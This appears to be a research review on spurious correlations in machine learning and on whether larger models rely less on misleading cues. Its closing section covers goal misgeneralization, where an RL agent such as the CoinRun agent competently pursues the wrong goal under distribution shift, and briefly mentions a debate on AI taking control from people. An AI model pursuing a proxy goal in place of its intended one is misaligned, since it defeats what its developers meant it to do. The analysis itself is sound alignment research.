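Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color correlates with the label, allows a more direct test of which data help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts with two groups of digits in which color and label correlate at +90% and +80%, and a third in which the correlation is −90%. Models that used color failed badly on the third group. Adding a training group with a correlation of +70% left a large gap between the worst group and the typical one, while adding a group with −80% made the gap much smaller. Both additions enlarged the training set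 and added a new domain, but only the second contained many distinguishing examples. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) reports that examples in which color is uninformative can also help if there are enough of them.

The loss of ordinary accuracy also appears in much larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two vision-language models (7 and 11 billion parameters), which answer questions about images, after fine-tuning them on mixtures of ordinary images and images with misleading cues. As the share of misleading images rose, the models became more accurate on kinds of misleading cues that were absent from the fine-tuning set, and less accurate on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may need shortcuts to score highly on ordinary images.

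### Downward trends in collected data

Researchers who plant a cue and then reverse it know roughly what they'll find. It is harder to say whether higher ID accuracy also goes with lower OOD accuracy in data collected for practical purposes. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in Camelyon17, the tumor dataset on which models with similar ID accuracy varied enormously in OOD accuracy.

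The researchers took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, using ten new seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They plotted each network's classifiers separately. In nearly every plot, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy as the number of passes varied. The new seeds made little difference.

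These classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so the group also trained batches of 24 classifiers with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla g_i(x)\cdot\nabla g_j(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla g_i(x)$ describes which features classifier $i$ is sensitive to for image $x$. The penalty is high when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so it pushes them to rely on different ones. In the resulting plots, ID and OOD accuracy rose together up to a point, after which further gains in ID accuracy came with lower OOD accuracy.

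Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because of how they selected models. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks in one plot, they saw a vertical line instead of downward trends. Wenzel and colleagues had found such a line in a large earlier study that reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A study that keeps only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy can't find a trade-off, since it discards models with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy but better out-of-distribution results.

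The group found that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. The four include waterbirds, which combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, and a dataset of research papers that shifts over time. On both, the training pass with the highest ID accuracy was often not the one with the highest OOD accuracy.

This evidence is enough to reject the claim that the trade-off never occurs in real data, but it is less informative about how much the trade-off matters. In the main experiment, the ordinary classifiers showed it only over a small range of ID accuracy, and the clearest trends came from classifiers deliberately made unusual. The classifiers also differed only in their last layer. Methods that use additional knowledge of the task had exceeded the best ID and OOD accuracies in the experiment, so the trade-off isn't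 a fixed property of the dataset. Teney and colleagues say that it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are.

They cite the CLIP experiments by Fang's group and doubt that more data would help, since a larger sample from the same source will have the same imbalances.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

A weakened cue may not be enough to produce a downward trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied the effect of also having wrong labels in the training data. They trained small networks on colored digits until the networks fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The test set had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. When few training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

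They repeated the experiment with satellite images selected so that the region of the world was a cue to the label. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks of varying depth and width, and tested them on a standard set of satellite images.

| Training labels | Errors on the training set | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Rising |
| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | None | Falling |
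| Noisy, with probability 0.5 | Some | Rising, but less strongly |

The spurious cue alone was not enough on these test sets, and neither were the wrong labels unless the network memorized them. The group also reports evidence that the wrong labels had this effect only when there was a spurious cue. This is consistent with the worked example, where the cue reverses completely. In Sanyal's experiments, the cue became weaker or lost its special role in the test, and a network could still do well if it had also learned the intended features.

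The proposed mechanism involves many irrelevant features. To memorize a wrong label, a classifier has to use details that have nothing to do with the class, and it ends up giving a little weight to each of many such details. If the shift then moves them in a direction that opposes those weights, the small effects add up. For a linear classifier that uses $m$ irrelevant features, the probability that the shift turns a correct positive answer into an error is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, with

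$$\Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are lower and upper limits on the size of the weights on those features, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift opposes the weights, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift, and $C$ is the highest score among the positive answers. The result applies when $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma m$. The total push from the shift grows in proportion to $m$, but its random variation grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so a classifier that uses more irrelevant features is more likely to fail.

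More data can make this worse. In the group's simulations, a larger training set always raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when a fixed share of labels was wrong. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more irrelevant features to memorize them. However, the satellite experiment used a very high rate of label noise, and the effect depended on training until no errors remained. Stopping earlier or using stronger regularization restored a rising trend.

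### Failures that an average can hide

To find the groups of examples that a rising overall trend can hide, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. The method then searches for a subset $s$ of a fixed size that gives the lowest correlation across models:

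$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big).$$

The researchers tested each subset on models they had not used to select it. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | OOD examples | Largest subset with a falling trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
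| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The selected camera-trap pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training pictures, with bobcats centered in the frame in daylight.

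A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some, so the comparisons with other subsets matter. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect wasn't simply picking difficult or mislabelled pictures. When the researchers selected examples with one family of architectures and tested them on another, the effect on the chest X-rays was weaker but still present.

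These checks make it likely that the subsets reflect something real about the data and the models. They don't show that a spurious cue is responsible, since nobody identified a cue and changed it. In the chest X-rays, the category for other pleural conditions made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a modest difference. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. For accuracy to trend upward on the full X-ray set, it must rise more than about three times as fast on the other 16,433 images as it falls on the 55,000. The decline within the subset may therefore be shallow, although it affects most of the patients.

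Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal. The correlation between their ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because these models weren't trained specifically on the ID data and so had less opportunity to learn its particular cues. The public test images may also have been in their pretraining data.

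### Whether the benchmarks contain reversed cues

There is a reasonable defence of accuracy on the line. On most of the natural shifts that researchers have collected, including shifts in time, place and equipment, accuracy under shift rises with ordinary accuracy. Specialised methods have also had trouble improving on ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods on seven datasets and found that carefully done ordinary training matched the state of the art on all of them. If spurious cues did great harm on these datasets, methods designed to avoid them should have had an advantage. One could also argue that a correlation that still holds in new data isn't spurious.

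In their benchmark audit, Salaudeen and colleagues accept the rising trends but call most of the benchmarks misspecified, because their spurious cues don't change in a harmful way. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states that a test is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses under the shift or its signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the worked example, this means the cue keeps less than about 36% of its strength. The audit proves that accuracy on the line disappears when the audit's conditions hold.

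*Spawrious* (2023) points out that in the satellite data, the mix of labels differs between African and non-African regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. A model that uses the region as a cue can therefore keep using it on the test images. On the paper's own benchmark, which has deliberate spurious cues, ordinary training came last among the methods tested, 7.3 points behind the best one on average. So the earlier finding that ordinary training is hard to beat may depend on which datasets researchers chose.

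Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays, but which learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model could score well at a new hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube. That score could hide the model's errors on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis but have no tube for the model to detect.

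A developer may not be able to detect such a problem by estimating OOD accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current estimation methods fail when groups in the data differ in a strong spurious correlation, though they work reasonably well on subsets without one.

The audit recommends that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, which goes further than its proof. A clear rising line shows that a benchmark doesn't meet the conditions, but a benchmark can lack one and still not meet them, because near-identical images, random variation between training runs and wrong labels can all weaken or remove the trend. The OODSelect results also complicate the recommendation. The chest X-rays have a strong rising line overall, so they would fail the audit's test, even though most of the images belong to a subset with a falling line.

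Situations in which some event changed a known cue are more informative. The audit suggests natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Benchmarks built from these situations can test whether a model still performs well when a cue stops being predictive or reverses. They can't measure how often that happens in use, because researchers would have chosen them for containing such a change. Existing benchmarks can't measure it either if their makers never checked what happened to the cues.

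## Whether larger models rely less on spurious cues

When researchers know which cue misleads a model, they can train networks of several sizes on the same data and compare them on only the examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. A larger network might do better on these because it can learn an intended feature that is too difficult for a smaller one. But it might do worse, because a network with enough parameters can fit the training data without learning the intended feature, by using the cue for most examples and memorizing the exceptions.

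### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, divided each of two image datasets into four groups by label and spurious cue, and found that larger models had a higher error rate in their worst group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and gender was a spurious cue because few of the men are blond. In Waterbirds, the task was to identify the kind of bird, and the cue was the background. The larger models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, which are both distinguishing examples because the cue suggests the wrong label.

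Ordinary training minimizes average error, so a group with about 1% of the examples has little influence on it. To correct this, Sagawa et al. divided each example's loss by its group's share $\hat p_g$ of the training set, which gives the four groups equal total weight. On CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 models of different widths. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of a pretrained network's features and used the number of combinations as the model size.

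| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks wide enough to fit every example | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough combinations to fit every example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger models.

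The extra weight stops working once a model fits every training example, because the loss on each one is then close to zero and multiplying it by a hundred changes very little. Many solutions fit all the examples, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends to find one that requires little memorization.

Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 training pictures show a bird on its usual background and 500 don't, and that the bird's shape is harder to read and gives the wrong answer in 10% of pictures. A network that relies on the background has to memorize the 500 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorize 1,000, so relying on the background takes less memorization. Deleting 9,000 of the ordinary pictures leaves 500 with the usual background and 500 without it. A network that relies on the background still has to memorize 500 pictures, but one that relies on shape has to memorize only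 100, so the network should use shape.

Sagawa's group proves a version of this for linear classifiers, where training settles on the smallest weights $w$ that fit the data and each memorized example adds to them. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number for which the cue misleads, and $\sigma^2$ the strength of the random details that the classifier uses to memorize. If the cue is much less noisy than the intended feature, some classifier that relies on the cue satisfies

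$$\lVert w\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},$$

while every classifier that ignores the cue has

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 \ge \gamma_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2},$$

with positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$. When exceptions are rare, the first quantity is much smaller. In a setting where the cue misleads in at most 1 of 2,001 examples, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. A reweighted model that cannot memorize gets less than a quarter wrong.

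The argument suggests deleting examples from the larger groups until all four are the same size, though this seems wasteful. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on everything, and about the same average error. With the balanced data, larger networks did better both on the worst group and on average. So increasing model size hurt or helped depending on the composition of the training set. But balancing the groups requires knowing what the cue is and which examples contradict it.

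### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Developers often don't know the spurious cue, so they can't reweight or balance the groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used ordinary training and varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. Some networks started from random parameters, while others were pretrained on another dataset, such as ImageNet.

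| Task | Group with the most errors | Its share of the training set | Effect of size in pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | Fewer errors |
| CelebA, blond hair | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | Little change |
| CelebA, lipstick | Earrings without lipstick | 4,516 of 162,770 (2.8%) | Little change |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | Sentence with a negation that does follow | 1,483 of 205,357 (0.7%) | Fewer errors |

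On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Among networks trained from scratch, size made almost no difference on any task. Larger networks did not do worse in any series.

This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because Sagawa's group also found high worst-group error at every size under ordinary training. Reweighting improved the small networks, but the large ones lost that improvement by memorizing. Without reweighting, they had no such improvement to lose. Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of only 39% on Waterbirds and 58% on blond hair, compared with 85% and 88% for a method that uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss. They recommend larger pretrained networks only when those labels are missing.

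Pretraining seems to be part of why size helped. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land to teach it that the background doesn't matter. ImageNet shows many kinds of bird in many places, and a larger network may have retained more information from those pictures. Pretraining might also explain why size did so little on CelebA, since ImageNet pictures are labeled by object rather than by facial features. Pham's group did not test either explanation.

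Larger networks are usually more accurate on ordinary data, but they may still rely on spurious cues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ordinary training involves a trade-off between reliance on a cue and test loss. Relying on the cue can therefore improve in-distribution performance, as in the earlier example with two features.

### A few hundred counterexamples

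In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest evidence on how size interacts with distinguishing examples. They trained models on MultiNLI's 393,000 sentence pairs but looked at a different cue. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second sentence usually follows from the first. The HANS test set contains pairs in which it doesn't. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists."

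A parallel experiment used pairs of questions from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Two questions with the same words usually have the same meaning. The PAWS test set includes pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning. For example, swapping "smart" and "dumb" turns a question about whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb into one about whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart.

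BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. RoBERTa has the same architectures but was trained on ten times as much text. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
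| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, where random guessing gets 50%, size clearly helped. Tripling the number of parameters raised BERT's accuracy by 9 points but RoBERTa's by only 3. Pretraining the base model on ten times as much text added almost 12 points. HANS accuracy also rose steeply with ordinary accuracy across the four pretrained models, so some or all of the gain from size may reflect higher ordinary accuracy. On PAWS, the larger model was slightly better in one pair and slightly worse in the other, and RoBERTa-large's results varied a great deal between runs.

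The training data gave all of these models some evidence that word overlap is unreliable. Tu's group found 727 pairs in MultiNLI, about 0.2% of the training set, in which all the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first. To see how much such pairs mattered, they took all the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow and removed those with the most word overlap first. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models were close to random guessing on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did no harm. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others, which is the only sign that size or extra text helped when counterexamples were scarce.

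The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs. That is many more than the 727 exact cases, so this experiment doesn't show that a few hundred examples accounted for all of the robustness. A narrower test on the Quora task comes closer to showing this. BERT-base scored 45.9% on PAWS when it trained on the Quora questions and several related datasets. After the researchers removed 228 Quora pairs with identical words and different meanings, roughly six in every 10,000 training examples, it scored 38.2%. That is about 6 points lower than the 44.3% it scored when they removed 228 random pairs instead.

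How many counterexamples a model needs depends on the cue. When Tu's group trained directly on examples from the two difficult test sets, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. HANS is built from a handful of sentence templates, whereas the PAWS sentences are longer and more complex. MultiNLI also has more counterexamples of some HANS types than of others. About 85% of its 727 pairs are of the simplest type, where the words overlap but not in the same order. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on that type and 63.9% on pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. It still beat BERT-base by 11 to 13 points on every type, so its extra pretraining text also helped with exceptions that are rare in MultiNLI.

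Training time affects these comparisons too. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs leveled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model learned the counterexamples more slowly than the other examples. A researcher who stops training when ordinary accuracy stops rising may therefore blame a model's size for a weakness that longer training would have reduced.

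Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models learn more from the few training examples that contradict a spurious cue, but do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the training set. Their largest models are tiny by present standards, so the finding doesn't settle whether much larger language models would do the same.

### Polar bears on grass

The training sets of image-text models are hard to sort into groups because they contain hundreds of millions of images or more. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) grouped test images instead. Their benchmark, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each animal, kept the background on which one CLIP model did best and the one on which it did worst. That model recognized 98% of polar bears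 on snow but 71% on grass, and 88% of vultures against the sky but 42% in trees.

They then tested published CLIP models of different sizes, trained on different datasets. DataComp and DFN in the table are strictly filtered web datasets. The number after a dataset's name is its size in image-text pairs.

| Network | Training data | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
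| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

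The best evidence in favor of size comes from networks trained on LAION-2B, where the drop fell from 20.0 points in the smallest network to 10.6 in the largest. Training on five times as many LAION pairs reduced the drop by less than 2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset of the same kind contains the same correlations. The source of the data still mattered, since ViT-L/14 trained on a billion filtered pairs had a smaller drop than the much larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on 2 billion unfiltered ones.

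The drop in accuracy shrinks as models move up an accuracy line, so comparing drops overstates what size contributes. On the probit scale, the gap between accuracy on the usual backgrounds and on the others is 0.54 for ViT-B/16 and 0.42 for ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B. If the gap had stayed at 0.54, the larger model's drop would have been 14.5 points, so one would expect more than half of the improvement from better animal recognition alone. Wang's group reports that larger CLIP models also have higher effective robustness. That may be right, but the advantage is small between models with similar accuracy on the usual backgrounds. ViT-B/16 trained on DFN gets 85.0% on those backgrounds and 70.6% on the others, and ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B gets 85.7% and 73.1%.

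CounterAnimal also reverses the usual result, in which CLIP models are more robust than ImageNet classifiers. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels and a CLIP version trained on DFN both get 85.0% on the usual backgrounds, but on the unusual ones the ImageNet model gets 75.0%, 4 points more than the CLIP model. Wang and colleagues infer that CLIP has learned its own spurious cues from web data. But they chose the photographs based on where a CLIP model failed, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage.

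They also question whether CLIP's training objective protects it from such cues. Their mathematical setting is nearly the same as the one in which Xue's group found that detailed captions help, except that the cue can be stronger than the intended feature. Accuracy on misleading examples was 69% in the earlier worked example, where the two were equally strong, but the formula gives 50% if the cue is 1.5 times as strong. In an experiment with colored backgrounds that matched the object in 80% of training images, fine-tuning CLIP with its own objective worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background color.

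### Counting background-driven errors

CounterAnimal attributes the whole loss of accuracy to the background, but photographs of vultures in trees may also differ from photographs of vultures in the sky in pose, distance and lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with OCCAM, a method that masks out the background before classification. For some large CLIP models, masking barely changed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of photograph, so background cues can't be the only cause of the gap in those models. For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, for example, it stayed at around 10 points.

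Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate the causes by finding which parts of an image produced each wrong answer. Their method groups similar patches of the image, hides one group at a time from the network, and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted category falls. They count an error as background-driven if the most important regions lie mainly outside the object. On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easier photographs and 46.6% of the harder ones, but only 6.2% of the errors in the easier set and 7.3% of those in the harder set were background-driven. By this measure, background-driven errors account for roughly a tenth of the difference between the two error rates. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

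The group then built COVAR, a benchmark in which an image generator places objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 different backgrounds. Other versions change the object's size, viewpoint or position. Three of the 18 models they tested were trained on the same data, LAION-2B, but differed in size.

| Network | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, object size also changed | Background-driven share of errors |
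|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |

The larger networks were slightly more accurate, but all three made background-driven errors on about 7% of images with new backgrounds (the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share of errors), so a drop in these errors doesn't explain the gain. When the object's size also changed, background-driven errors fell modestly, from 25% of all images for ViT-L/14 to 22% for ViT-bigG/14. The comparison leaves out small networks, and on CounterAnimal a large part of the gain came from the step from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14. On COVAR, though, that step didn't reduce the background-driven share of errors with either OpenAI's data or DataComp.

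Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone won't remove reliance on backgrounds and recommend better-chosen training data. Their results support the conclusion about scaling better than the recommendation about data. For ViT-L/14, the background-driven share on new backgrounds varied little, from 15.7% with either of the two filtered datasets to 16.9% with LAION-2B. For ViT-B/32, it was higher with DataComp (23.6%) than with OpenAI's original data (14.0%). Patch size sometimes mattered more than model size or training data. With DataComp, the share was 14.2% for a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, nearly 10 points lower than with 32-pixel patches.

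COVAR may also miss some reliance on cues. Suppose a model depends on seeing sky to recognize a vulture and misidentifies a vulture in a tree. Because the sky is absent, no region of the image represents that cue. The wrong answer may then match the bird's shape best, in which case the error counts as a confusion between similar animals. COVAR therefore probably underestimates background reliance, while CounterAnimal probably overestimates it.

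*From What to How* (2025) uses another measure and finds that larger CLIP models are consistently better at telling true pictures of a category from pictures that contain only a cue for it. They are also better at telling true pictures from pictures of unrelated categories, so this improvement too may reflect better recognition in general.

### Fine-tuned language models

A high score on a language task doesn't show that a larger model has learned the intended feature. Pham and colleagues cite an earlier study in which BERT-large still did well on a test of argument comprehension when logically necessary parts were hidden.

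*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests larger models, three versions of Llama with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It trains them with SFT, in which a model imitates sample answers, and with DPO and KTO, in which a model learns from judgments of which answers are good. The level of spurious correlation is either 10% or 90%. The table shows accuracy on one instruction-following task.

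| Spurious level and method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, DPO | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| 90%, DPO | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| 90%, SFT | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| 90%, KTO | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |

The largest model beat the smaller ones by a few points when trained with DPO but did worst when trained with SFT. On a second instruction task at the 10% level, SFT and KTO left every model at or near zero, while DPO left the 3-billion model at 34% and the 70-billion model at 0.3%. A more than twentyfold difference in size had no consistent effect. These results cover a few artificial tasks, and the Llama 3 models are well behind the strongest models of 2026. The results still show that a model with tens of billions of parameters cannot be counted on to ignore a cue in its fine-tuning data.

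### What the data contained when size helped

The CelebA results are the simplest example of how the effect of size depends on the data. Blond men made up 0.9% of the training set. Larger networks did worse on them under reweighting and about the same under ordinary training, but better when all four groups were equally common.

In the experiments with rare exceptions and ordinary training, size helped only when a network had both useful pretraining and examples that separated the intended feature from the cue. Pham's group gave networks trained from scratch the same 56 waterbirds on land as the pretrained ones, but the larger ones did no better. When Tu's group removed the counterexamples but kept the pretraining, most of the language models fell to chance whatever their size. A larger pretrained model seems to learn more from each exception, perhaps because it already represents the intended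 feature and needs only a few examples to favor it over the cue. Having both wasn't always enough, since larger pretrained networks did no better on CelebA, even with 1,387 blond men in the training set.

The image-text results are harder to interpret because nobody has counted the training images that break the usual link between animal and background. A collection of 2 billion web images very likely includes some polar bears on grass, at least from zoos, and the larger networks tested on CounterAnimal may have learned more from these examples than the smaller ones did. Alternatively, they may have learned about bears in general and not needed such images. Training CLIP models of several sizes on a dataset with photographs of polar bears on grass removed would distinguish between these explanations.

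## Whether larger models can be expected to abandon spurious goals

The hope that size will cure goal misgeneralization rests on a short argument:

1. Larger models are more robust to distribution shift.
2. An agent that pursues a spurious goal in a new situation has failed to be robust to distribution shift.
3. So larger models will abandon spurious goals.

In an online discussion, one participant made a claim similar to the first step, that a bigger model and more data should have roughly similar effects. The discussion was about an essay by Barak and Edelman, who doubt that AI systems will take control from people through superior long-term planning. The participant thought larger networks would remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but pointed out that CLIP and other models trained on more data lie above the accuracy line on natural shifts. If size and data did have similar effects,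 the findings about CLIP's training data would also suggest that larger models are more robust. The image experiments give little reason to treat the two as interchangeable.

### Two senses of "more robust"

Larger models usually make fewer errors on shifted data, but this may be only because they move along the accuracy line. There is much less evidence that extra parameters raise a model above the line. Li's group saw this improvement with CLIP's vision encoders, but Miller's group did not see it with small CIFAR-10 classifiers.

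The linear trend between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift offers little reassurance about spurious goals, because it appears mostly on shifts where the cues that worked in training still work. A spurious goal does harm when it and the intended goal call for different actions. The closest counterpart in image experiments is a cue that reverses, in which case the classifier that best fits the training distribution can do worse than guessing. Larger pretrained networks did somewhat better on a few real tests of this kind, such as waterbirds on land, but their training data included some exceptions to the cue.

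### An agent can stay competent and pursue the wrong goal

The second step of the argument is too coarse because it treats a spurious goal as one more failure of robustness. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that led to reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways such an agent can fail under a distribution shift. It can lose its capability and get stuck or act at random, or it can act as competently as before but earn little reward because it is pursuing a different goal. The paper calls only the second failure goal misgeneralization.

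Their formal test compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions that an agent went through:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ ranges over goals the agent might have, $d$ over fixed rules that map what the agent sees to an action without any goal, and $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. To check the definition, the researchers generated paths on a small grid and calculated how likely each type of path was to come from a goal-directed agent.

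| Behavior | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal after it has moved | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it happens on a memorized route | 0.07 |

The agent that walks to the goal's old position looks as purposeful as the one that finds the new position. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable for large environments, so it is more useful as a definition than as a detection method.

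An ordinary score under shift mixes capability and goal together. In the coin game, CoinRun, let $c$ be the probability that the agent gets through a level without dying or getting stuck, $g$ the share of levels on which it goes for the coin, and $h$ the chance that an agent heading for the end of the level touches the coin on its way. Then, roughly,

$$P(\text{coin}) = c\,\big[\,g + (1-g)\,h\,\big].$$

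Suppose $h$ is 0.6 and the agent never goes for the coin, so $g = 0$. If a larger network raises $c$ from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 48% to 57%. The agent has become more robust by the usual measure, but its goal has not changed.

The numbers are invented, but real ones look similar. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and then played 50,000 levels that separated the coin from the end. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 points more than a baseline that cycled at random through three ways of moving right. According to the paper, the whole difference plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

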